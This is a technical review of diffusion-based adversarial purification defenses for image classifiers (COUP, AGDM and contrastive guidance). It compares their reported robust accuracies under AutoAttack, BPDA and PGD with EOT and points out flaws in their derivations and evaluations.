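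The strength of the guidance also depends on the classifier's confidence. If only two classes matter and m is the difference between their log-probabilities, the gradient for the leading class is

∇log p = (1 − p) · ∇m

When the classifier is 99.9% confident, the factor 1 − p is 0.001, so the purifier denoises almost as it would without guidance. Near the decision boundary, the factor rises to one half. The guidance therefore has little effect at first on a confidently misclassified image. If denoising then brings the image back toward the true class, the guidance grows and opposes that movement until the image crosses the boundary, after which it helps keep the image in the true class. Zhang and colleagues report that the guidance is such a small part of each step that they turned off reduced-precision arithmetic to keep rounding from damaging it.

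Nguyen and colleagues call relying on a classifier's predictions before purification "highly risky". Their diagram shows a misled classifier pushing attacked images away from the boundary and further into the wrong class. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection to COUP in support of AGDM, which is guided by an adversarially trained classifier.

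An earlier defense used confidence guidance without a diffusion model. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) put a layer in front of the classifier that finds the predicted class and changes the input in two gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in that class. The layer was meant to hinder attackers by moving each image away from the decision boundary. Correctly classified images stay correct, so standard accuracy hardly changes.

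Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out that making a classifier more confident in its answer doesn't change the answer. Alfarra and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 79.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with their layer. Using RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted labels, Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% both with and without it. Perturbations computed on the bare classifier reduced accuracy to 63.7%, again with or without the layer. Croce and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to the layer's high confidence almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and deprives attacks of useful gradients.

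Lowering the classifier's confidence instead of raising it doesn't solve the problem. Croce and colleagues also tested a defense that tries to lower confidence in the initial answer, on the theory that wrong answers are easier to change than right ones. Across three robust classifiers, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 63.0% to 61.0% for the first, stayed at 59.2% for the second and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% for the third.

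COUP differs from the anti-adversary layer in that its denoising can change the predicted class. Guidance toward the leading class works against correcting a wrong label, so any correction must start with the denoising or the noise. Guidance can, however, help protect a correct label.

A diffusion model may also make an ordinary classifier a better guide. *DiG-IN* (2023) describes a way to study classifiers by optimizing a diffusion model's inputs until the generated image has a chosen effect on the classifier. The changes tended to be meaningful rather than adversarial, even when the classifier wasn't robust. However, *DiG-IN* sends gradients through the whole generation process, while COUP applies the classifier's gradient directly to the pixels. Meaningful changes can also still flip the label if they move the image toward the wrong class.

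### The case study

Zhang and colleagues tracked the classifier's confidence during purification to show how guidance works. They attacked the unguided version of COUP with APGD-ce, a variant of PGD from AutoAttack that sets its own step size, and collected 14 images on which the attack succeeded. They then purified these images with and without guidance. For this test they turned off the random noise in the reverse process.

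Without guidance, the classifier's average confidence in the true class declined during purification. After about 90 steps, it dropped suddenly to a very low level, and the classifier favored the attacker's class instead. With guidance, confidence in the true class rose rapidly at the start, and the classifier labeled the purified images correctly.

The early rise indicates that the true class was already leading on most of these images, since guidance raises the probability of the leading class. The perturbations evidently worked through the purifier, which gradually turned images the classifier still recognized into ones it didn't. Guidance is well suited to this kind of failure. The case study doesn't include the more dangerous situation in which the attacker's class leads from the start.

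The attack was also a transfer attack, with perturbations computed against the unguided purifier and tested on the guided one. Any substantial change to a purifier is likely to rescue some images that were selected because the original version failed on them. An attacker who knew about the guidance could look for a perturbation that makes the classifier rank a wrong class highest at the first step. That should be easy within the usual perturbation budget, which is enough to reduce the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero.

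### Why the attacker needs second derivatives

An adaptive attacker wants to know how a small change in x_adv affects the classifier's loss after purification. By the chain rule, this requires the derivative of every purification step with respect to its input. For COUP, that derivative is approximately

I + β_t · ( ½I + ∂score/∂x + λ∇²log max_y p(y | x) )

The update already contains a gradient of the classifier, so differentiating the update produces the matrix of second derivatives, ∇²log max_y p. For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. The attacker doesn't have to write it out, because the attack only needs to multiply it by a vector, which takes about one more backward pass through the classifier. But the attack has to do this at every step.

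Zhang and colleagues include the second-derivative term in their own attack and compute the gradients with the adjoint method, as Nie and colleagues did for DiffPure. The attack therefore accounts for the guidance, unlike one that simulates only the unguided purifier.

Second derivatives can still give the attacker a poor picture of what the guidance does. WideResNet classifiers, the kind used here, normally consist of units whose output is piecewise linear. Away from the points where a unit switches on or off, the second derivatives of m are zero, and in the two-class case only the curvature of the probabilities remains:

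∇²log p = −p(1 − p) · ∇m ∇mᵀ

This also vanishes when the classifier is very confident. More importantly, the guidance jumps when the leading class changes, and the derivatives on either side contain no information about the jump. Gradients therefore give an attacker almost no information about the change that would help most, when the attacker's class takes the lead. Numerical errors in the adjoint method could also place a point on the wrong side of such a jump.

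An attack that Croce and colleagues used on another defense could avoid part of this problem. They averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images, rather than using only the final purified image, which pushed all of them toward misclassification. The attack reduced the defense's robust accuracy from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%. Against COUP, the same approach would directly push the wrong class toward the lead early in the run, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing it.

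### COUP's own results

The main tests compare COUP with DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack in its standard mode and in a mode for randomized defenses, and report the lower of the two robust accuracies.

| Attack | DiffPure, standard | COUP, standard | DiffPure, robust | COUP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.02% | 90.04% | 70.64% | 73.05% |
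| AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.03% | 92.58% | 78.58% | 83.13% |
| BPDA with EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.02% | 90.04% | 81.40% | 83.20% |

COUP did better in every comparison, but most of the differences are small for a sample of 512 images. Its lead under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack is about 12 images, and sampling error alone is about two percentage points for each figure. Its ℓ2 lead of about 23 images is more convincing. There are no error bars because one full AutoAttack evaluation took about 18 days on two A100 GPUs.

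BPDA gives some evidence about the danger of a wrong leading class. It skips the purifier when computing gradients, so its perturbations target the classifier fairly directly, and many of the attacked images probably started out misclassified. COUP did slightly better than DiffPure on these images, by about nine, whereas we would expect it to do worse if guidance usually preserved the attacker's label. This suggests that a wrong leading class does only modest harm at λ = 1, perhaps because the guidance is so weak while the classifier is confident. We can infer little from this about an attacker who deliberately exploits the guidance.

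The AutoAttack figures also depend on adjoint gradients, which can overstate robustness. COUP leads DiffPure by 2.41 points in these figures, but DiffPure's figure fell to 46.84% under Lee and Kim's stronger attack.

COUP also omits DiffPure's forward noise, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of guidance. Zhang and colleagues tested COUP without guidance under APGD-ce and attribute most of the improvement to guidance. On CIFAR-100, they added confidence guidance to a different purifier that directly raises the image's likelihood. Guidance increased robust accuracy under APGD-ce at 8/255 from 38.67% to 40.55%. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report a worse result for COUP's guidance than for unguided DiffPure on CIFAR-100.

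Guidance made almost no difference when there was no attacker. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), the classifier alone classified 87.80% correctly. Unguided purification raised this to 92.60% and guided purification to 93.00%, a difference of two images. Computing the guidance increased the time to purify one image from 6.9 to 7.7 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also tried COUP with a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Under an ℓ∞ attack with APGD-ce, COUP raised that classifier's robust accuracy from 70.90% to 77.15%. They caution that its lower standard accuracy, 92.44%, may lead to inappropriate guidance. The 6.25-point gain includes the effect of purification itself, and they do not report results for the same classifier with an unguided purifier. An adversarially trained classifier should still be safer to use for guidance than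 an ordinary one, because it is harder for the attacker to make it rank the wrong class first on x_adv.

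## Guidance from an adversarially trained classifier

AGDM (adversarial guided diffusion model), Lin and colleagues' purifier, uses two classifiers, whereas COUP uses one. The first steers the denoising and is trained so that small perturbations hardly change its output. The second is an ordinary classifier that labels the purified image.

### Two conditions in one step

AGDM noises the attacked image up to level t*, as DiffPure does, and then conditions each denoising step on both a label y and the attacked image itself. If y and x_adv are independent once x_t is known, Bayes' rule gives

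p(x_t | x_{t+1}, y, x_adv) ∝ p(x_t | x_{t+1}) · p(x_adv | x_t) · p(y | x_t)

The first factor is the diffusion model's usual step, and the last is the robust classifier's probability for y. For the middle factor, Lin and colleagues use a heuristic similar to GDMP's:

p(x_adv | x_t) ∝ exp( −D( f(x_adv), f(x_t) ) )

Here f(x) is the list of scores that the robust classifier gives to the classes. GDMP measures the distance between pixels, whereas AGDM measures it between these scores, so two images that look quite different can still count as close. The same steps as in Dhariwal and Nichol's derivation then shift the mean:

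x_{t−1} drawn from N( μ + s·Σ·∇log p(y | x_t) − s·Σ·∇D( f(x_adv), f(x_t) ), Σ )

One line of the published derivation has a plus sign before ∇D, which would push the image's scores away from the input's. The sign should be minus because the heuristic is exp(−D), and it is minus in both the final formula and the algorithm.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Both y and x_adv depend on the clean image, and noise has removed part of that image from x_t. So x_adv still contains information about y even when x_t is known, and multiplying the two factors counts some of the same evidence twice.

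The algorithm in the 2024 paper takes only x_adv as input, so the label y has to come from a classifier, but the paper doesn't specify how. The defender could use the robust classifier's top class for x_adv throughout the run, or update the label from x_t at every step, as COUP does.

### Output distance is a form of class guidance

In their appendix, Lin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare outputs during training. If D is the same divergence, the two guidance terms turn out to be closely related. Let q be the class probabilities that the robust classifier gives to x_adv, and p_t those it gives to x_t. Let e_y be a list with a 1 for class y and 0 for every other class, and J the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels of x_t. Then

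∇log p(y | x_t) = Jᵀ(e_y − p_t)

−∇D = Jᵀ(q − p_t)

The first term pulls the image toward a single class, while the second pulls it toward the mixture of classes that the robust classifier predicts for the attacked image. The second term, which keeps the image close to the input in the classifier's output space, is therefore class guidance with a soft label.

On CIFAR-10, the distance term uses the classifier's ten probabilities for x_adv instead of the image's 3,072 color values, so the attacker's pixel pattern can't enter the guidance directly, as it does in GDMP. The attacker can still change the ten probabilities, which are the numbers that matter most for the label.

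A hard label makes this worse. Suppose only two classes matter, "truck" and "ship", and the classifier gives x_t a 50% chance of being a truck. If it gives x_adv a 55% chance, the distance term pulls toward "truck" with a weight of 0.05 and the label term with a weight of 0.50. If the attacker lowers the 55% to 45%, the distance term's weight changes only to −0.05, but the label flips to "ship" and the label term's weight changes to −0.50. Adversarial training limits how far the probabilities can move, but when two classes are nearly tied, a small movement can still reverse most of the guidance.

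### The training loss

Lin and colleagues train the robust classifier by minimizing

L( f(x), y ) + λ · max over δ of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

averaged over the training images. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. For the second, the training procedure searches for the perturbation within the budget that changes the classifier's output most, and penalizes that change. The weight λ is 6 in the main experiments. The loss has the same form as TRADES, an established method of adversarial training.

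The more direct approach is to train the classifier to predict the true labels of attacked images, using the loss L( f(x + δ), y ). The second term in AGDM's loss instead penalizes any difference between the classifier's outputs on the attacked and clean images, even if the clean output is wrong. A classifier that gave every image the same scores would minimize this term, and only the first term rules that out. Keeping the terms separate lets the defender balance them through λ. The second term also suits the classifier's role in the distance term, where the error in the guide is exactly the difference between f(x + δ) and f(x).

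None of this training involves the diffusion model. In an earlier method, AToP (adversarial training on purification), some of the same researchers fine-tuned the purifier itself on attacked images. Each training attack then requires gradients through the whole purifier. For a diffusion model with 70 denoising steps, an attack of ten iterations would take 700 forward and backward passes through the network for every training image. AGDM avoids this by attacking only the guide, so the guide is never trained on attacks designed against the complete defense.

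Other methods train the diffusion model itself adversarially. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) adds perturbations computed with a classifier's gradients during diffusion training. In *ADBM*, Li et al. train a model to go directly from noised attacked images back to the clean originals. AGDM has the advantage of working with any pretrained diffusion model.

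### How hard a robust classifier can push

A robust classifier's output changes little when the pixels change little, so its gradients are small and should move an image only slightly.

A rough calculation shows how little the guidance can move the image. With t* = 70, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.23 at the start, and the values of β_t over the run add up to about 0.055. If s = 1, Σ = β_t and there are two competing classes, the two guidance terms together can shift a color value by at most about 0.11 times the derivative of m with respect to that value, where m is the difference between the classes' log-probabilities. A full-budget attack moves a typical value by 0.063, and for the guidance to move it that far, the derivative would have to be about 0.57. If all 3,072 values had derivatives that large, an attack could change m by about 110, and no robust classifier is that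 sensitive.

The calculation ignores any amplification by later denoising steps, but it suggests that the guidance can't simply push the perturbation back out. The guidance may matter mainly for images near a decision boundary, where a slight push decides the class. The implementation could also push harder than the formula implies, because the algorithm sets Σ to σ_t, the paper's symbol for the standard deviation, not the variance. Taken literally, this would make the total push about 34 times as large.

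The guide also has to classify noisy images, but AGDM's training loss uses only clean and attacked images. Robustness to small perturbations probably helps, but the noise at step 70 is several times as large as the largest perturbation the budget allows.

### Results under AutoAttack

Lin and colleagues ran their main tests on 512 randomly chosen images with a WideResNet-28-10 as the final classifier, using t* = 70 and s = 1. The table compares AGDM's robust accuracy with the figures they list for an unguided purifier and for COUP.

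| Data and budget | DiffPure | COUP | AGDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70.64% | 73.05% | 78.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.58% | 83.13% | 86.84% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.19% | 40.62% | 46.09% |

AGDM's standard accuracy was 69.73% on CIFAR-100 and 90.82% on CIFAR-10, compared with COUP's 90.04% on CIFAR-10. Under the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, AGDM classified 26 more images correctly than COUP, about twice the sampling error of the difference. Under the ℓ2 attack, Lee and Kim's unguided purifier scored 86.48%, two images behind AGDM. That purifier runs eight times on each image and combines the results of ten such purifications, so an elaborate unguided defense can match AGDM in this test.

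AGDM also used less noise than DiffPure's usual 100 steps, which could account for some of the difference in standard accuracy.

As with DiffPure, these AutoAttack figures are best read as upper limits. Lee and Kim found that PGD with EOT is the stronger test, and Dou and colleagues cite later evidence that supports this. Lin and colleagues knew of the problem and also ran PGD with EOT, and AGDM still outperformed the other purifiers they compared.

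Lin and colleagues also varied λ under the ℓ2 attack. As λ increased, robust accuracy rose and standard accuracy fell. They say that AGDM mitigates the conflict between the two, but this experiment shows that the conflict remains and that λ controls it. The experiment is also the best evidence that the guide's robustness matters, because λ affects only the guide.

### How much comes from the robust classifier

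AGDM adds adversarial training to a defense that otherwise has none. Lin and colleagues compare AGDM with versions of DiffPure and COUP that use only ordinary classifiers. Some of AGDM's lead may therefore come from having an adversarially trained classifier, whether or not it guides the denoising.

Two further tests would help to separate these effects:

- Use the robust classifier alone, without purification.
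- Purify without guidance and let the robust classifier label the result.

If either matched AGDM, the guidance would be unnecessary. The 2024 paper reports neither test. Another useful test would be to average the robust and ordinary classifiers' predictions after unguided purification, since AGDM may benefit simply from using a second network.

The closest evidence comes from Lee and Kim, who put adversarially trained classifiers behind an unguided purifier. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using PGD with EOT at 8/255, and used five denoising steps for the robust classifiers. The first row shows their results for an ordinary classifier under the same attack.

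| Final classifier | No purification | 100 noising steps | 200 noising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 44.77% | 50.43% |
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Stronger adversarially trained classifier | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

Without any guidance, replacing the ordinary classifier with a robust one raised accuracy by 9 to 13 points at 100 noising steps. AGDM's lead over DiffPure under AutoAttack was smaller, at 7.5 points. Both robust classifiers were more accurate without a purifier. Nie and colleagues had found that purification and adversarial training reinforce each other, but they used adjoint gradients, which produce a weaker attack.

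These results leave the question open for AGDM. It scored 64.06% under PGD with EOT, higher than both robust classifiers scored with purification but lower than the stronger one scored without it. The tests used different numbers of denoising steps, which affects robustness, and neither robust classifier is the one that guides AGDM. The stronger classifier is also a much larger network than the one in AGDM's test.

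In a separate set of results with a ResNet-50, a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 49.0% on its own under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack, while DiffPure scored 70.0% and AGDM 78.1%. If the robust classifier were right on 49% of the images that DiffPure gets wrong, it could in principle add about 15 points to DiffPure's accuracy. AGDM's gain over DiffPure is 8.1 points, about half of that. The robust classifier's predictions might therefore be enough to explain the gain, provided that they rarely replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

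The case for using the robust classifier as a guide is somewhat stronger on clean images, at least for the ℓ∞ budget. In Lin and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests with PGD and a WideResNet-28-10, the adversarially trained classifiers had standard accuracies of 87.5% to 88.6%, about two to three points below AGDM. An ordinary final classifier can recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but so can better training data. One adversarially trained classifier that used additional synthetic images reached 93.27% standard accuracy, with 71.07% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In the ℓ2 tests, the adversarially trained classifiers had standard accuracies of 90.9% to 94.0%, all above AGDM's 90.4%.

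### Attacks the guide wasn't trained on

Adversarial training prepares a defense for particular attacks, unlike unguided purification, and AGDM could inherit that weakness through its guide. Lin and colleagues tested this with StAdv, an attack that slightly distorts the image by moving pixels instead of changing their colors. They used the same noise level as Nie and colleagues, t* = 125, so this test compares AGDM with DiffPure more cleanly than the main tests do.

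| Defense, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | Standard | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained against StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Trained against all three | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
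| AGDM | 89.3% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 59.4% |

The first three rows show how poorly adversarial training carries over to a very different attack, but AGDM stayed ahead of DiffPure under all three attacks. The paper doesn't state which type of attack the guide was trained on. If it was an ℓ∞ attack, the usual choice for TRADES on CIFAR-10, that could explain why guidance added 8.1 points under ℓ∞ but only 4.4 under StAdv. On 512 images, a gain of 4.4 points could be due to chance.

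Most of the protection against StAdv therefore comes from the diffusion model, and the guide does no visible harm. The guide may be harmless here because StAdv has to fool the final classifier, and a distortion that does so doesn't necessarily mislead the guide. A harder test would use StAdv to change the guide's output first. The 4.8% in the first row suggests that a guide trained only against ℓ∞ attacks would have little defense against this, and the attacker could then choose the class AGDM steers toward.

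Lin and colleagues argue that AGDM can adapt efficiently to new attacks because the defender only has to retrain the guide, not the diffusion model. This does reduce training, but the classifier trained against all three attacks did worse on each of them than the one trained against that attack alone. A guide that has to cover many attacks will therefore probably be weaker against each.

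## Contrastive guidance without labels

COUP and AGDM steer toward a class that a classifier has picked, and the attacker may have influenced that choice. Contrastive guidance compares the images in a batch and pushes their features apart, without picking a class. The theory is that an image is easier to classify when it differs clearly from the rest. Bai, Huang and colleagues applied this idea to purification in *Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance* (2024).

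### The contrastive loss

A contrastive loss uses a feature extractor F, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The loss compares the features of one image, the anchor, with those of several others. One of these, the positive, should have features similar to the anchor's and is often an altered copy of the same picture. The rest, the negatives, should have features that differ from the anchor's.

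The standard version is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It works like a multiple-choice question in which the network has to pick the positive out of a set of candidates:

ℓ = −log[ exp(F(x_a)·F(x_p)/τ) / Σ_k exp(F(x_a)·F(x_k)/τ) ]

Here x_a is the anchor, x_p is the positive, and the sum runs over all candidates. The dot product measures how similar two lists of features are, and the fraction is the probability of picking the positive.

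The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the positive and 0.5 and 0.1 to two negatives. At τ = 1, the positive gets a probability of 47%, and the closer negative gets 60% of the rest. At τ = 0.1, both figures are 98%. At a low temperature, nearly all of the loss's repulsion is therefore between the anchor and the negative most similar to it.

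Lowering the loss moves the anchor's features in the direction

(1/τ) · ( F(x_p) − Σ_k w_k F(x_k) )

where w_k is the probability of picking candidate k. The positive attracts the anchor, and the candidates repel it in proportion to their similarity. Nothing in the formula depends on a label.

### From making training data to purifying

Bai and colleagues adapted the method from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2022), which used it to generate extra images for adversarial training. Ouyang and colleagues theorize that a classifier learns more from synthetic images whose classes are further apart. On CIFAR-10, contrastive guidance changed the trained classifier's robust accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 points, depending on the sampler and the number of images.

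Ouyang and colleagues also found that guidance sometimes changed the category of a generated image. This is harmless when making training data, because a separate classifier labels each image afterward, but in purification it means the purified image no longer belongs to the input's true class.

Bai and colleagues purify a whole batch at once:

1. Add noise to every image in the batch up to level t*, usually 0.1.
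2. At each denoising step, take each image in turn as the anchor. One choice of positive is the same image one step earlier, and the negatives are the other images in the batch at the current step.
3. Compute the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to the anchor, multiply it by a guidance scale λ, and add it to the diffusion model's estimate.
4. Take the denoising step, and classify the images at the end of the run.

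The published formula would raise the contrastive loss instead of lowering it, because it adds λ∇ℓ to the diffusion model's estimate, which the paper calls the score. The plus sign is correct in Ouyang and colleagues' version because the estimate is the predicted noise, which the sampler subtracts. The theory in the purification paper uses the correct direction, so this is probably a slip in notation.

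Using the anchor's own previous version as the positive adds little information. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual practice of scaling every feature list to unit length. With that scaling, the two versions have almost the same features, so the attraction nearly vanishes and repulsion from the negatives dominates. Bai and colleagues' formula doesn't include the scaling, so the positive strengthens the anchor's current features, whether they are right or wrong.

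InfoNCE also treats images of the anchor's own class as negatives. In a balanced CIFAR-10 batch, about one image in ten shares the anchor's class, and these images tend to repel it most because their features are the most similar. Ouyang and colleagues show the effect in simulations with two classes, where unlabeled losses spread the points of each class into a ring, while a loss that used the true classes made them more separable.

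Bai and colleagues also use a hard-negative loss that tries to correct for this:

ℓ = −log[ g_p / ( g_p + (m/τ⁻) · h ) ]

Here g_p is the exponentiated similarity between the anchor and the positive, m is the batch size, and τ⁻ is the probability that a random image belongs to another class. The term h is the average similarity to the negatives, weighted towards those closest to the anchor, minus an estimate of the contribution from same-class images. The estimate uses an assumed share of same-class images, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 0.1.

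### The Gaussian model and its attack

The theory behind the purifier uses two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and data of the form

x = yμ + ξ

where μ is a fixed signal and ξ is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions. A linear classifier learns from n examples by averaging:

θ = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i = μ + (1/n) Σ y_i ξ_i

The classifier labels x by the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩, the dot product of θ and x. The second part of θ is noise memorized from the training examples. When d is very large, the noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and to μ, and the classifier labels its training examples correctly with high probability.

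The attack in the theory exploits the memorized noise:

δ_i = −32n · (‖μ‖²/d) · y_i · Σ_j y_j ξ_j

The attack pushes example i against the noise part of θ, so ⟨θ, x⟩ changes sign. But ⟨μ, x⟩ keeps its sign because the noise vectors are almost perpendicular to μ. The attack therefore fools the classifier without moving the example across the true boundary between the classes.

This is an odd choice for an attacker. Under the conditions of Bai and colleagues' lemma, δ is more than about 32√n times as long as μ. An attacker with that budget could easily add a perturbation of length 2‖μ‖ along the signal, which would turn an average example of one class into an average example of the other. No purifier could then recover the original class.

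For the denoising, Bai and colleagues assume that the diffusion model knows the exact score. With α_t = e^(−t) as the weight of the original data at time t, it is

score = tanh( α_t⟨x_t, μ⟩ ) · α_t μ − x_t

Because tanh has the same sign as its argument, the denoiser moves a noisy example toward the class the example is already closer to, even without guidance.

Theorem 3.4 is meant to show that unguided purification recovers the class as long as t* isn't too large. Recovery requires y⟨x(0), μ⟩ > 0, where x(0) is the purified example, but the theorem only gives an upper bound on this quantity. The proof also drops the starting value when it adds up the steps. It does contain a useful lower bound at the start of denoising, which puts the noised example on the correct side of the boundary with high probability. A repaired proof might build on this bound, but the example is on that side only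 because the attack never moved it across the boundary.

The theorem is about the sign of ⟨μ, x⟩, but the attacked classifier uses θ. To correct the classifier's answer, purification must also remove δ along the memorized noise, which the theorem doesn't cover. The reverse equation can't remove this part of δ because it combines the random noise of the stochastic process with the score coefficient of the deterministic one, which is half as large. In directions perpendicular to μ, the remaining terms cancel and noise accumulates. With the correct coefficient, the denoiser would shrink δ.

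### Which way the guidance pushes

To analyze guidance, Bai and colleagues assume a perfect feature extractor, F(x) = ⟨μ, x⟩. A defender who had one could classify images by its sign and ignore the memorized noise, so there would be no need for a purifier under the theory's own attack. With the anchor serving as its own positive, the guidance is

2⟨x_t, μ⟩μ − Σ_j w_j ⟨x_j, μ⟩μ

The first term points toward μ or −μ, depending on the current sign of ⟨x_t, μ⟩. The paper's claim that it points toward yμ, the true class, therefore holds only if the noisy example is on the correct side.

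Suppose the true class is y = 1, μ has length 2, and an attacker has moved an example across the boundary to ⟨x_adv, μ⟩ = −1. If the added noise happens to undo the flip, guidance helps:

⟨x_t, μ⟩ = +0.6

guidance = 2 · 0.6 · μ = +1.2μ, toward the true class

If it doesn't, guidance strengthens the wrong class, the same hazard as in COUP:

⟨x_t, μ⟩ = −0.6

guidance = 2 · (−0.6) · μ = −1.2μ, toward the attacker's class

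With Ho and colleagues' schedule, 100 steps of noise would undo this flip about 7% of the time. Since the noise is symmetric, the probability of undoing it is below one half at any noise level.

Mao and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* that attacks aimed only at the classifier also disturbed contrastive features, raising the contrastive loss. They repaired the input by changing it in small steps to bring that loss back down. Because these attacks disturb the features, though, a defender can't assume the features still indicate the true class when purification begins.

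Bai and colleagues assume that the negatives belong to the opposite class, in which case they push the anchor toward its own class. Without labels, the defender can't ensure that the negatives come from the opposite class. The table continues the example with other images at the class centers, where ⟨x_j, μ⟩ is +4 or −4. Each entry is the total guidance as a multiple of μ, and a positive entry means that the guidance points toward the anchor's true class.

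| Other images in the batch | Anchor at −0.6 | Anchor at +0.6 | Anchor at +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first term only) | −1.2 | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| All from the opposite class | +2.8 | +5.2 | +12.0 |
| Half from each class | +2.7 | −2.7 | +4.0 |
| All from the anchor's class | −5.2 | −2.8 | +4.0 |

If all the negatives come from the opposite class, the guidance can bring an anchor on the wrong side back to the correct one. In a balanced batch, it pulls any anchor between about −2 and +2 toward the boundary, from either side. This happens because the weighting makes the images most similar to the anchor repel it most, and those images are on its side of the boundary.

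The algorithm differs slightly from this calculation because the gradient treats the positive as a constant when it is the image from the previous step. This halves the first term, so a typical anchor at +4 in a balanced batch would get almost no push. Real features have many dimensions and the classes are less symmetric, so the table doesn't predict accuracy on photographs, but it does contradict the general claim that contrastive guidance moves images toward the true signal.

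Bai and colleagues also cite a proof by Lu et al. that contrastive training can yield exact guidance. That proof assumes unlimited data and model capacity, and it covers guidance from an energy function learned with a contrastive loss, not guidance from the gradient of the loss itself.

### Accuracy on photographs and traffic signs

Bai and colleagues compared their purifier with DiffPure on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes.

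| Data and attack | DiffPure, standard | Contrastive, standard | DiffPure, robust | Contrastive, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.02% | 91.41% | 70.64% | 82.81% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.03% | 93.75% | 78.58% | 84.38% |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA with EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.02% | 92.61% | 81.40% | 81.94% |
| Traffic signs, AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 77.35% | 78.91% | 42.19% | 69.53% |
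| Traffic signs, AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.50% | 84.37% | 59.38% | 71.35% |
| Traffic signs, BPDA with EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 80.00% | 80.00% | 61.43% | 61.25% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 62.50% | 57.82% | 8.60% | 24.22% |

The guided purifier's results under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests samples of 128 images. Sampling error would then be three to four points for most of the robust accuracy figures, too little to explain the gains of 12 to 27 points under AutoAttack. The loss of standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 amounts to only six images and could be chance.

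DiffPure's 8.60% on CIFAR-100 looks too low. Lin and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.19% for the same attack and budget, well above the guided purifier's 24.22%. The gain on CIFAR-100 may therefore be due more to an unusually low baseline figure than to guidance.

The gains almost disappear under BPDA. Bai and colleagues describe BPDA as a weaker attack, but it did more damage to their purifier than AutoAttack did. On traffic signs, robust accuracy was 61.25% under BPDA and 69.53% under AutoAttack. DiffPure, in contrast, was damaged more by AutoAttack.

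An appendix to the same paper reports attacks that had no access to the purifier's gradients. In this setting, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 77.86% for DiffPure, 77.80% for GDMP and 77.08% for the contrastive purifier. Under PGD with EOT, it was 84.44%, 86.00% and 84.83%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, all three were within 0.3 points. Guidance made no clear difference to how well the purifier removed perturbations aimed at the classifier.

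Results in the same appendix cast doubt on the headline result. The contrastive purifier scored 77.08% against an attacker without its gradients and 82.81% against an attacker with them. Access to the gradients can't actually make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can still use any perturbation found without them. The purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably no higher than about 77%, and the gradients AutoAttack used were evidently not much help in attacking it.

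The effect of randomness supports the same conclusion. The guided purifier had 91.67% standard and 82.81% robust accuracy with the stochastic sampler, and 93.75% and 69.79% with the deterministic one. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text mistakenly reverses which sampler did better on each measure.) Without random noise during denoising, the guided purifier was no more robust than DiffPure, which has a published robust accuracy of 70.64%.

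### Later comparisons

Pei and colleagues (2025) and *Divide and Conquer* (2025) tested the contrastive purifier with PGD and EOT, using Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients, and give the same figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the smaller classifier, WideResNet-28-10, the contrastive purifier reached 49.22% robust accuracy and DiffPure 56.84%. If DiffPure's true figure is the 46.84% that Lee and Kim reported, the contrastive purifier was about two points ahead instead of eight behind. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, the contrastive purifier reached 48.83% and DiffPure 51.13%.

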